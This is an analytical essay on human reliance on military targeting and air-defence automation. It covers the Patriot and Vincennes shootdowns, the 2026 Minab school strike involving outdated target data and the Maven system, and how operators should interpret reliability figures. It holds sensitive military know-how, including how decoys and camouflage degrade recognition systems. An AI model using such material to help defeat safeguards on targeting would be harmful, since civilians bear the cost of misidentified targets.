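### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot air-defence crews in the same war had less information to compare. On 23 March 2003, a US battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

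The wrong data in these cases was only seconds old. Patriot's computer classifies each object on its radar by features such as speed, height and path, and shows the crew the result as a symbol. The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Tornado appeared as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The software's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were broad enough that an aircraft descending towards its airfield could meet them.

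The crew checked the track using identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. No reply came, probably because the Tornado's IFF equipment had failed. Missiles never reply either, so the silence seemed to confirm the label. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Other units had a wider picture of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

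A person decided to fire at the Tornado, so keeping a human in the loop did not prevent the error. Automatic fire played a larger part in the loss of the F/A-18, as the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado was shot down, crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false ballistic-missile track appeared, probably because of interference between radars, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them in case they were needed. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

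A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined both losses in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It judged that Patriot had done well against Iraq's missiles. But Iraq made only nine missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries were surrounded by friendly aircraft. The task force found that IFF had performed very poorly, a weakness already seen in training exercises. It also found that people assumed air-defence systems routinely shared and matched their tracks, although the links and software to do this did not exist, and a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, it found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army trained operators to trust its software. The task force wanted operators to have more control, supported by new displays and training.

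John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, led a review of the system's human side. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that tests in the 1980s had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army did not fully correct the problem or make sure that crews understood it, and its training rewarded fast reactions and unquestioning trust in the machine. When a crew saw "anti-radiation missile" on the screen in 2003, nothing there told them that such labels had been in doubt for 20 years. Provenance for a computer's judgment should therefore include the method behind it and that method's past errors.

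Hawley puts more weight on training and the task force more on equipment, but both were needed in the Tornado case. Without a second source, even a sceptical crew would have had only the symbol, the silence and a minute to choose, and a well-connected crew might not have asked anyone if it never questioned the symbol.

### USS Vincennes in 1988

People can also misreport correct data. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry compared the crew's statements with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but several sailors reported that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

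The crew's use of the equipment produced one false clue. An operator had probably left the identification query pointed at Bandar Abbas airport after the airliner took off, and so attributed a military aircraft's reply to the airliner. Crew members then repeated "F-14" to one another across the ship, which was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. Fogarty concluded that stress and expectation had led people to distort what they read without realizing it.

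The large screens did not display the correct altitude, so the crew had to look for it on a smaller readout. A history attached to the radar track would have done little to help people who misread the track itself. But the false F-14 report gained authority as it passed from person to person, so this can happen without a computer network.

### What the Maven Smart System does

By 2026 American staffs no longer had to combine most of this information by hand. At a Palantir conference in March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described Maven's role in the war with Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven collected radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data and merged them into one picture of the battlefield. It then identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generated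 courses of action, including the direction of attack and the weapons to use.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) adds that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets and help rank them. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarize documents for it.

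Albergotti's sources say the military uses AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets, such as a launcher that has just left its shelter. Buildings usually come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades, so the likely errors differ. Software that picks out a launcher in today's video may misread a current image, while software that takes a building from an old list can process the entry perfectly and still pass on a ten-year-old mistake.

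### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, after the school day had begun. According to Just Security, the compound was hit three times. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second strike hit that room.

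Counts of the dead in the Minab strike range from 157 to 182. A UN mission gave the lower figure, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported the higher one, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, 25 Democratic senators cited reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children. They wrote that if those figures are right, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

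The school stood beside buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of their base. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. People who knew its findings said the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the database of potential targets, had sent US Central Command data that coded the building as military. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, then used this outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

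Observers had several chances to notice the change. The table combines the Times's report with two later accounts. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays an investigation by the Los Angeles Times. Yuan's (2026) *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, from China's state news agency, summarizes reporting by CNN.

| Date | Evidence about the building |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the building and the base in one compound |
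| By 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes in a digital tool that the site has changed |
| After 2019 | Analysts review the site several more times, but nobody updates the target database |
| December 2025 | Images show people apparently playing in the school yard |
| February 2026 | The target database still lists a military site |

Public evidence showed even more clearly that the site was a school. The New York Times found images of a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website and had been online for years.

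The analyst's 2019 note did not help because the tool that held it was not connected to the target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. The Decoder reports that its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule and that the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to MIDB. False data spread too easily through the network in Blatt's near-miss, whereas in Minab a correction failed to spread.

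Repeated reviews may have made matters worse. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) complained that officials had continued to revalidate the school as a legitimate military target after the analyst raised concerns. A review without new evidence adds no information about a building, but it gives the entry a recent date and another official's approval, so the next reader has more reason to believe it.

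The United States had made a similar mistake in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its staff were "spread thin".

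### The warnings in the databases

Central Command had several checks for targets of this kind, according to Albergotti's sources. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who sees something odd can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones, pixel by pixel. But a reviewer with only outdated information is unlikely to see anything odd, so the best check for detecting change may depend on someone already suspecting it. The Decoder describes a further, optional step called target vetting, which tests the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

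In July CNN reported that, according to three sources, the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" (summarized in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Yuan adds that both MIDB and MARS showed that officers had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated those that threatened US forces most directly, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, including the school, were still out of date when the war began.

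If these sources are right, at least some people could see how old the data was, unlike Blatt's pilot. The machines displayed a warning and people chose to proceed, so better provenance alone would not have prevented that decision.

The form of the warning may still have mattered. A notice that information about Iranian targets needs updating applies equally to a missile base and a school. A commander who reads it learns that the list contains errors but not where they are, and can only recheck everything or accept the risk. It would have been much harder to approve a target without rechecking it if the notice had read "analyst reported possible school, 2019", and the information needed to write that notice existed.

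Rechecking everything may also have been feasible. If each site took two hours, which is only a guess, 50 analysts could recheck 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week. The senators noted in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered after two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was already hard to find people for the work. The shortage of analysts helps explain the failure, but it was also a reason to use fewer old targets on the first day.

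### Human error or overreliance on AI

In an early account in March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered AI and other data programs, but that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. A week later, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people who knew about parts of the campaign had reached the same conclusion. Albergotti also argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

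Bloomberg published a different account in September, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) summarizes it in the strongly partisan newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The review reportedly found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. The headline goes further by naming only AI as the cause. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

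Both accounts can be true because they explain different parts of the failure. A person classified the building and people failed to correct the entry, so the original error was human. Overreliance on AI may explain why nobody found the error later. If staff believed that Maven had combined all the relevant data, they had less reason to open the original record or look at a recent photograph. That would be automation bias, which can happen even when the software introduces no errors.

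"Recommended" is also ambiguous. Maven may have identified the site from sensor data, or it may have ranked an entry already on the target list. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets independently, and Albergotti's description of how the military chooses fixed targets makes the ranking explanation more likely. But the two could look much the same to an officer at a screen. An old entry in a new list of recommendations seems to be supported by modern analysis, even if the program has only copied it.

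Reports also differ on Claude's role. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. No account shows that Claude processed the Minab entry.

Albergotti's argument that AI would probably have caught the mistake depends on what data the AI could read. A program that searched the web and compared photographs might well have found the school, but one that read only the target database would have repeated the label. On 28 February, Central Command had the database's information in front of it, whatever other tools it owned. The argument supports using AI to check old records, but it does not show that the AI in use had no part in the failure.

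Most of this evidence comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect an agency, a commander or a program. The official findings, which remain secret, could settle several points, including what Maven displayed about the building and its age. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, according to Cohen. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Cooper called the investigation complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. The school would not become a lawful target just because an active base next door might have been one.

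Cohen's sources also say that Central Command restricted access to the interviews and that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the in-depth intelligence review that the DIA usually conducts after a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation replaced that review and had to be independent of the agencies involved. Independence was sensible because the DIA had supplied the faulty data. But commanders were still launching strikes, and restricting the findings to a handful of officers made it harder for others to check their own targets for the same fault.

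Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the Pentagon would not publish the inquiry's report before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The report was still unpublished on 23 October, when EconoTimes reported that the UN mission had found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Cooper's testimony that the incident "correlated" with a US attack is the closest the military has come to an admission.

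### What Central Command changed

Central Command has meanwhile worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's coverage. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity near targets and must follow stricter rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

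These changes address the right weakness. A comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts recommended to the Los Angeles Times, could have flagged the Minab school for a person to examine. It would also produce false alarms, because public maps contain errors and an enemy could list a missile store as a school to protect it. A mismatch is therefore best used as a reason to check the target again. If staff cuts contributed to the strike, as the Pentagon review reportedly found, more flags will not help unless analysts have time to investigate them.

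The changes also leave in place the oldest part of the system, the military's authoritative databases, and Maven cannot correct outdated entries in them. If an analyst uses Maven to discover that a listed barracks is now a clinic, somebody still has to change the original record. Until then, as in 2019, the correction is in one system and the error is in another, and any other program that reads the database will receive the outdated entry.

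## What reliability figures an operator needs before acting on a machine's advice

A machine with current and correct data still makes mistakes. Suppose an air-defence officer knows that the software labelling radar tracks is "95% accurate", and it has just labelled one track hostile. The chance that the track really is hostile could be 95%, 28% or less than 2%, depending on what share of all tracks are hostile and which kinds of mistake the software makes. The officer can't work out either of these from the 95% figure.

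### One thousand radar tracks

Suppose the software examines 1,000 tracks, of which 20 are hostile. It catches 95% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alert | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Software says "not hostile" | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of hostile tracks that raise an alert, here 19 of 20. The false-alarm rate is the share of other tracks that raise one, 49 of 980. The base rate is the share of all tracks that are hostile, 2%. But the officer wants to know what share of the alerts are right. This is the positive predictive value, 19 of 68, or 28%. The negative predictive value is the share of "not hostile" labels that are right, 931 of 932, or 99.9%.

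Bayes' rule gives the first of them directly. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, then

P(hostile, given an alert) = hb / [hb + f(1 − b)]

The numerator is the share of all tracks that are hostile and raise an alert, and the denominator is the share that raise an alert, hostile or not. In the example, the ratio is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or 28%.

If half of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, as they might be during a large attack, the same software raises 475 correct alerts and 25 false ones. An alert is then right 95% of the time, but a "not hostile" label is wrong 1 time in 20 instead of 1 in 932. The software's overall accuracy is 95% in both cases.

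| Share of tracks that are hostile | Alerts per 1,000 tracks | Alerts that are right | "Not hostile" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 95% | 95% |
| 10% | 140 | 68% | 99.4% |
| 2% | 68 | 28% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 59 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 51 | 2% | more than 99.99% |

Patriot crews in 2003 worked at a lower base rate than any in this table, because friendly flights so heavily outnumbered Iraqi missiles.

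The machine with the higher overall accuracy can be the worse one to rely on. With 20 hostile tracks in 1,000, software that never raised an alert would be right 98% of the time and would miss every attacker. Research that describes an aid by a single score has the same weakness. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, a laboratory study from 2001, used aids that were correct about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. An aid that is correct 75% of the time might make all its errors by missing enemies, or all of them by flagging friends as enemies, and a gunner should treat those two aids very differently.

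People find it difficult to judge how likely an alarm is to indicate a real threat. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) give three reasons in *Not all information is equal*. Operators often have to guess the base rate, they may ignore it even when they know it, and they confuse "95% of threats raise an alarm" with "95% of alarms are threats".

A briefing can also change an operator's idea of the base rate. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of Canadian defence research, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided which of the soldiers they met were enemies. In rounds where the briefing warned of a general threat, the reservists reported more enemies, but they were not significantly better at spotting the real ones and misidentified slightly more friends and neutrals.

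### How probable a threat must be

Even an officer who knows that an alert is 28% likely to be right cannot tell from this figure alone whether to fire. That depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, F the cost of engaging something that is not hostile, and M the cost of letting a hostile aircraft through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because it is a mistake only if the track is not hostile. Holding fire has an expected cost of pM. Firing is the better choice when

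pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false engagement are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%, and an alert that is right 28% of the time is well below it. If a miss would be ten times worse, perhaps because the track may be a missile aimed at a crowded ship, the threshold drops to 1/11, or about 9%, and the same alert is enough. If a false engagement would be nine times worse, as it might be near an airline route, the threshold rises to 90%. The 28% alert is enough to act on only if a miss is at least about 2.6 times as bad as a false engagement.

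Nobody can assign an exact value to an airliner or a ship, but the formula can still show where people disagree. Two officers may accept the same figures for the software and disagree about whether to fire because they weigh the mistakes differently, and better software will not resolve that. The formula also does not determine what is lawful. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, so they may not skip a feasible check even if the ratio of harms favours firing.

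Checking is often the best choice. Suppose either mistake causes a loss of 100 units and a check always reveals the truth. After an alert in the 2% case, the average loss is 28 units from holding fire and 72 from firing, so a check is worthwhile if it causes a loss of less than 28. After a "not hostile" label, the average loss from holding fire is about 0.1 units, so almost any check would lose more than it saves.

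Most warning systems calculate a continuous score and convert it into a yes or a no at some cutoff. A lower cutoff misses fewer dangers but causes more false alarms (Ugarov, 2026, *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*), so whoever sets it has already judged which mistake is worse. A cutoff chosen for a ship in open ocean may be far too low for an airfield full of friendly aircraft, and the crew can't tell this from the system's yes or no.

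A well-chosen cutoff can help people decide. In a randomized experiment with loan specialists, Hoong used a cutoff derived from theory to simplify an AI's risk scores. The specialists made better decisions with the simplified scores than with the raw scores or the loan application alone. This suggests that more detailed figures are not always more useful. But lenders know roughly what a bad loan costs, whereas the harm from a wrong decision in air defence can change within minutes.

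### Alerts and silence

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of following a machine in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting as if there is a danger when the machine raises an alert, and reliance means acting as if there is none when the machine is silent. Because "reliance" usually has a broader meaning, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second.

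In Meyer's analysis, compliance with alerts should depend only on how often alerts are right, and reliance on silence only on how often silence is right. With 20 hostile tracks in 1,000, the officer should doubt the alerts and usually accept the silence. An officer who trusted both equally would either fire at 49 aircraft that are not hostile or recheck 932 tracks without alerts to find one attacker.

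People do not fully separate compliance with a machine's alerts from reliance on its silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that missed dangers reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. By Meyer's logic, relying less on silence because of false alarms is an error, since a machine that raises too many alerts may be very dependable when silent. The error is natural because operators notice false alarms but may never learn of a miss.

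Frequent false alarms can lead people to switch a warning off. Ugarov cites the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig, which exploded in 2010. The crew had disabled the general alarm because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m., and this may have increased the number of deaths. A tired watch officer has the same motive to switch off software that raises 49 false alerts for every 19 real ones. Before first using such software, a crew therefore needs to know that most alerts will be false and that missing only one attacker in 20 requires accepting this.

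### Explaining a machine's errors

*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, reports three early experiments on military aids with nearly 275 university students. In one, students judged whether each of 200 pictures of military terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid or another person. Afterwards, half of them learned how many errors the aid had made, and each student chose whether to rely on it for ten pictures drawn at random from the set. Those told the number of errors rated the aid more highly, but students generally preferred their own answers.

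Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) investigated why in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*. Students again searched pictures for a soldier, with an aid called a contrast detector. For some students the aid made about half as many errors as they did, and for others about twice as many. Students expected the aid to perform well before they used it, but distrusted it after seeing it make mistakes, even when it made fewer than they did.

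Some students read an explanation that the detector looked for human-like shapes and could therefore mistake something like a tree's shadow for a soldier. These students trusted the detector and used its answers more. But the explanation raised trust even in detectors that did not deserve it.

An operator needs to know how often a machine fails as well as why. Knowing why is useful if it shows the operator where to look, as when an analyst who knows that shadows cause errors checks the alerts under trees more carefully. But an explanation of the cause doesn't show how often the machine fails, and in the experiment it seems to have worked partly as an excuse. In a later study, described in the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, participants watched soldiers work with a robot that sometimes misunderstood events. The robot's reliability affected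 their assessment of it more than whether it explained its reasoning.

### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested the effect of telling people the system's reliability rate. The simulated system attaches to a rifle and sends a laser query to a distant soldier. If the soldier is a friend, a transponder on his helmet replies. A reply means the soldier is certainly a friend. If there is no reply, the system reports "unknown", and the soldier may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

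Participants decided whether to shoot at soldiers in a simulated battlefield, with and without an identification aid. When the aid responded "unknown", the soldier was an enemy 67% of the time in one condition and 80% in another. If half of the soldiers are enemies, these figures correspond to friendly transponders failing half the time and a quarter of the time. Half of the participants knew the figure, and half had to work it out from experience.

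The researchers measured behaviour with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person tells enemies from friends) from response bias (how readily the person shoots when in doubt). A simple error count mixes the two. The researchers could calculate the best response bias from the share of enemies and the value of each outcome, then compare it with each person's actual bias. A participant who shot too readily at "unknown" soldiers was relying too much on the aid.

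Participants who knew the aid's reliability used the aid more appropriately. The others had difficulty estimating its reliability. According to Bryant, people who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to use it. The direct link between believing the aid was reliable and using it was weaker, which fits Lee and See's account that trust guides reliance.

Telling people a reliability figure before a mission is of limited use if it changes during the mission. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, therefore designed four displays that showed the aid's answer and its reliability at the same time. Two used a pie chart, and two used a "random mesh", a symbol that breaks up as reliability falls. One version of each combined the identity and the reliability in a single symbol, and the other showed them separately.

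In the first experiment, participants engaged simulated targets while using the displays. They used the aid more appropriately when the two pieces of information shared one symbol, and they told friend from enemy better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In the second experiment, participants saw only brief still scenes, and the mesh helped only at lower levels of reliability. A shooter looking at a target has little time to check a separate gauge, which may explain the first result. Displays of live confidence raise a further problem because the machine has to estimate its own reliability correctly.

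There is less evidence from real weapons. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), 12 US military police soldiers fired live ammunition while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was right either 100% or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had significant effects, as the experimenters expected. Twelve people are too few to show how different kinds of soldier would respond, but the result suggests that reliability also has effects outside computer simulations.

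### Which figure to give

Wang and colleagues told participants how often "unknown" meant an enemy, which is a predictive value. Manufacturers and testers more often report hit rates, because they can measure these without knowing the base rate where the machine will be used. Du and colleagues compared the two kinds of figure, along with overall accuracy.

Sixty participants had to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, a stand-in for controlling a swarm of drones, while looking for a person in four drone images. They could see only one task at a time. A detector called out "Danger" when it found someone. Each participant did 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one. A threat was present in 30% of trials. One group learned each detector's overall accuracy (74% for the weaker and 90% for the stronger), another its two predictive values, and a third its hit rate and correct-rejection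 rate, which is the share of safe scenes on which it stayed silent. The table shows how often participants left the images unchecked when the detector was silent, and their total score out of 15.

| Figure given | Silence accepted, weaker detector | Silence accepted, stronger detector | Score, weaker detector | Score, stronger detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
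| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

When the weaker detector gave no alert, it was right 92% of the time, but participants who knew only its hit and correct-rejection rates still checked most of those scenes. This checking hurt their steering and did not significantly improve their detection of threats. The choice of reliability figure changed how participants used the detector, although all three groups reported similar trust in it.

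The figures made no significant difference to compliance. Participants reported a threat without checking in only 18% to 33% of the weaker detector's alerts, although 54% of those alerts were right. Du and colleagues regard this as too much checking, and some participants said they found the steering boring. The researchers' standard is doubtful because they treat the predictive value as the ideal rate of following the detector, so that a person should accept 92% of silences if 92% are right. But the person cannot tell which 8% are wrong, so checking is worth the time either for every silent scene or for none. When almost half of all alerts are false, checking every one may also be sensible.

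Showing operators overall accuracy led to about the same total score as showing them predictive values. This seems to count against giving operators more than one number, but the result may not hold where threats are rarer than in this experiment. Here, the stronger detector's alerts were right 78% of the time, and its overall accuracy was 90%. With 20 hostile tracks in 1,000, the corresponding figures are 28% and 95%. Du and colleagues expected predictive values to help more when threats are rarer, but did not test this.

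Earlier studies gave mixed results. In one, people who supervised four drones did better when they knew how often the target-recognition software was right. In another, a rough statement of the hit rate brought no clear benefit. In a third, a sonar display used rings to show how likely each contact was to be a target, but the rings did not help people find targets.

The wording of the figures may also matter. Gardony recommends frequencies, such as "1 out of 10", because people understand them better than percentages, especially if they are less comfortable with numbers. A card for an air-defence crew might therefore read "of every 68 alerts, expect 19 to be hostile; of every 932 tracks marked not hostile, expect one to be hostile". The card would also need the assumed base rate and a second line of figures for when an attack is under way.

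### Experiments in 2025

A more realistic test used an F-16 simulator. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) asked 28 people, half of them military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, to attack air defences with the help of four uncrewed aircraft. The software combined the aircraft's sensor data and gave each of five tracks a confidence score. A score above 80% meant that the track was probably a real target and not a decoy, and under their rules the participants were to treat it as a recommendation to attack. They could check the score by opening each aircraft's data. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right.

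The experimenters controlled whether the scores were correct. According to the paper's text, all five were right in one mission and all five wrong in another. In a third mission the first three were right and the last two wrong, and a fourth reversed the order. Participants rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 on average in the missions that began with correct scores and 2.4 in those that began with wrong ones. A change partway through made no significant difference to average trust. Participants also followed more recommendations and identified tracks more accurately in the missions that began with correct scores.

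These results are a reason not to leave operators to learn a machine's reliability on the job. Three tracks are far too few to establish a rate, yet they seem to have set the participants' level of trust for the mission. Knowing the tested figures beforehand might have made the participants' trust steadier, although the study did not try this. The results also need caution because a table in the paper gives a different pattern of errors for two of the missions than the text does, and both researchers work for CAE, the simulator company that funded the study. In addition, a score that is wrong on all five tracks is much worse than anything a crew would normally encounter.

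Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked when people should see an AI's figures. In their fact-checking study, the best policy let the AI decide some cases alone and gave people the rest with its prediction, but showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. In the radar example, this would mean letting the software dismiss the 932 "not hostile" tracks and having officers investigate the 68 alerts using other evidence. This would use officers' limited attention well and never let the software fire. However, one attacker would be among the tracks that officers never examine, and an enemy would try to increase that number.

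### Reliability under different conditions

Each of these figures describes a particular task in particular conditions, and published figures for the Maven system's image recognition vary widely with those conditions. Bloomberg reported in *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and below 30% in snow. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), citing what US officials told Bloomberg, applies the "below 30 per cent" figure to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. It lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as other hindrances.

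The two accounts give the same number for different conditions, so either Maven did badly in both or journalists repeated the number without its context. It is also unclear what the number measures. "Correctly identified a tank 60% of the time" sounds like a hit rate. If so, it does not show how many of the objects Maven labels as tanks really are tanks, which is what a targeting officer needs to know.

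The figures are also old, and they probably understate what Maven can do now, because recognition software has improved since 2024 and Maven has changed since the Minab strike. The Independent also reports that in 2025 the head of the agency that runs Project Maven said it could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Even if 95% of those were right, 50 an hour would be wrong.

Even an accurate average can mislead an operator when conditions in the field differ from those in the test. Suppose a program identifies 90% of vehicles in clear weather and 30% in snow, and 95% of the test images are clear. Its test score is 87%. In a winter campaign where four days in five are snowy, it would identify 42%. An officer who had only the test score would expect the program to identify more than twice as many vehicles as it could.

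A system's error rate can depend as much on its position as on the weather. Cummings and colleagues report that Patriot's radar could show false targets when several batteries operated close together, so a test with one battery would not have revealed the false-alarm rate that crews faced in 2003.

Operators also need to know how many cases a reliability figure is based on. If a program finds 19 of 20 hostile aircraft in a trial, its measured hit rate is 95%, but the standard margin of error runs from about 75% to almost 100%. Splitting the results by terrain, weather and type of target leaves fewer cases in each group and widens the margins. Testers therefore have to choose between a more certain overall figure and less certain figures for specific conditions. The specific figures are more useful to a commander, provided that their margins of error are reported too.

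### When the enemy changes the conditions

The most serious objection to reliability figures in war is that an enemy tries to fool the machine. A test measures how the machine performs on a sample of cases, and an opponent who learns its weaknesses can make sure that the real cases come from outside that sample.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how DARPA engineers spent six days with a group of US Marines, training a system to detect people walking. On the seventh day, they challenged eight Marines to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. Its hit rate on walking Marines may have been excellent, but that figure no longer applied once the Marines had a reason to behave differently.

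The damage may not show in the figures an officer sees. Suppose better camouflage cuts the hit rate in the radar example from 95% to 60%. The software now misses eight attackers instead of one, yet its "not hostile" label is still right 99.1% of the time, because so few tracks are hostile. Decoys have a more visible effect. If the enemy launches 100 decoys and 80 set off alerts, the share of alerts that are right falls from 28% to 13%, and the crew may begin to ignore all alerts.

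Testers can partly answer the objection by hiring people to defeat the machine and reporting those results separately, as DARPA's engineers did. The operator would then have a range instead of a single figure, but might rely on the machine less as a result. *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, the registered plan for an experiment on estimating calories, predicts that people will depend less on an AI if they are told it is accurate in 65 to 95 of 100 cases than if they are told 80 of 100, although the midpoint is the same. In war some of that reluctance would be reasonable, because an enemy is trying to push the machine's accuracy towards the bottom of the range.

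An officer can also work out in advance how wrong a figure would have to be to change the decision. Suppose firing on a harmless track is as bad as failing to fire on a hostile one, so the officer should fire when the track is more than 50% likely to be hostile. If half of all tracks are hostile, the probability after an alert stays above 50% until the false-alarm rate climbs from 5% to 95%, so the officer can act without knowing the rate precisely. If only a tenth are hostile, the probability drops below 50% once the false-alarm rate passes about 10.6%. A modest number of decoys could raise the rate that far, so the officer should look for a second source with different weaknesses before firing.

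The enemy can deceive people as well as machines. In Bryant and Smith (2009), *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, participants wrongly shot more friends when friends might carry a conspicuous item that participants associated with the enemy. An officer who distrusts the software because of decoys still has to judge the decoys somehow, so the relevant comparison is between the machine and a person under the same attack. But one deception can defeat every copy of a program at once, while different people tend to make different mistakes. It is therefore safest to treat a figure from peacetime tests as an estimate of what the machine can do before the enemy has studied it.

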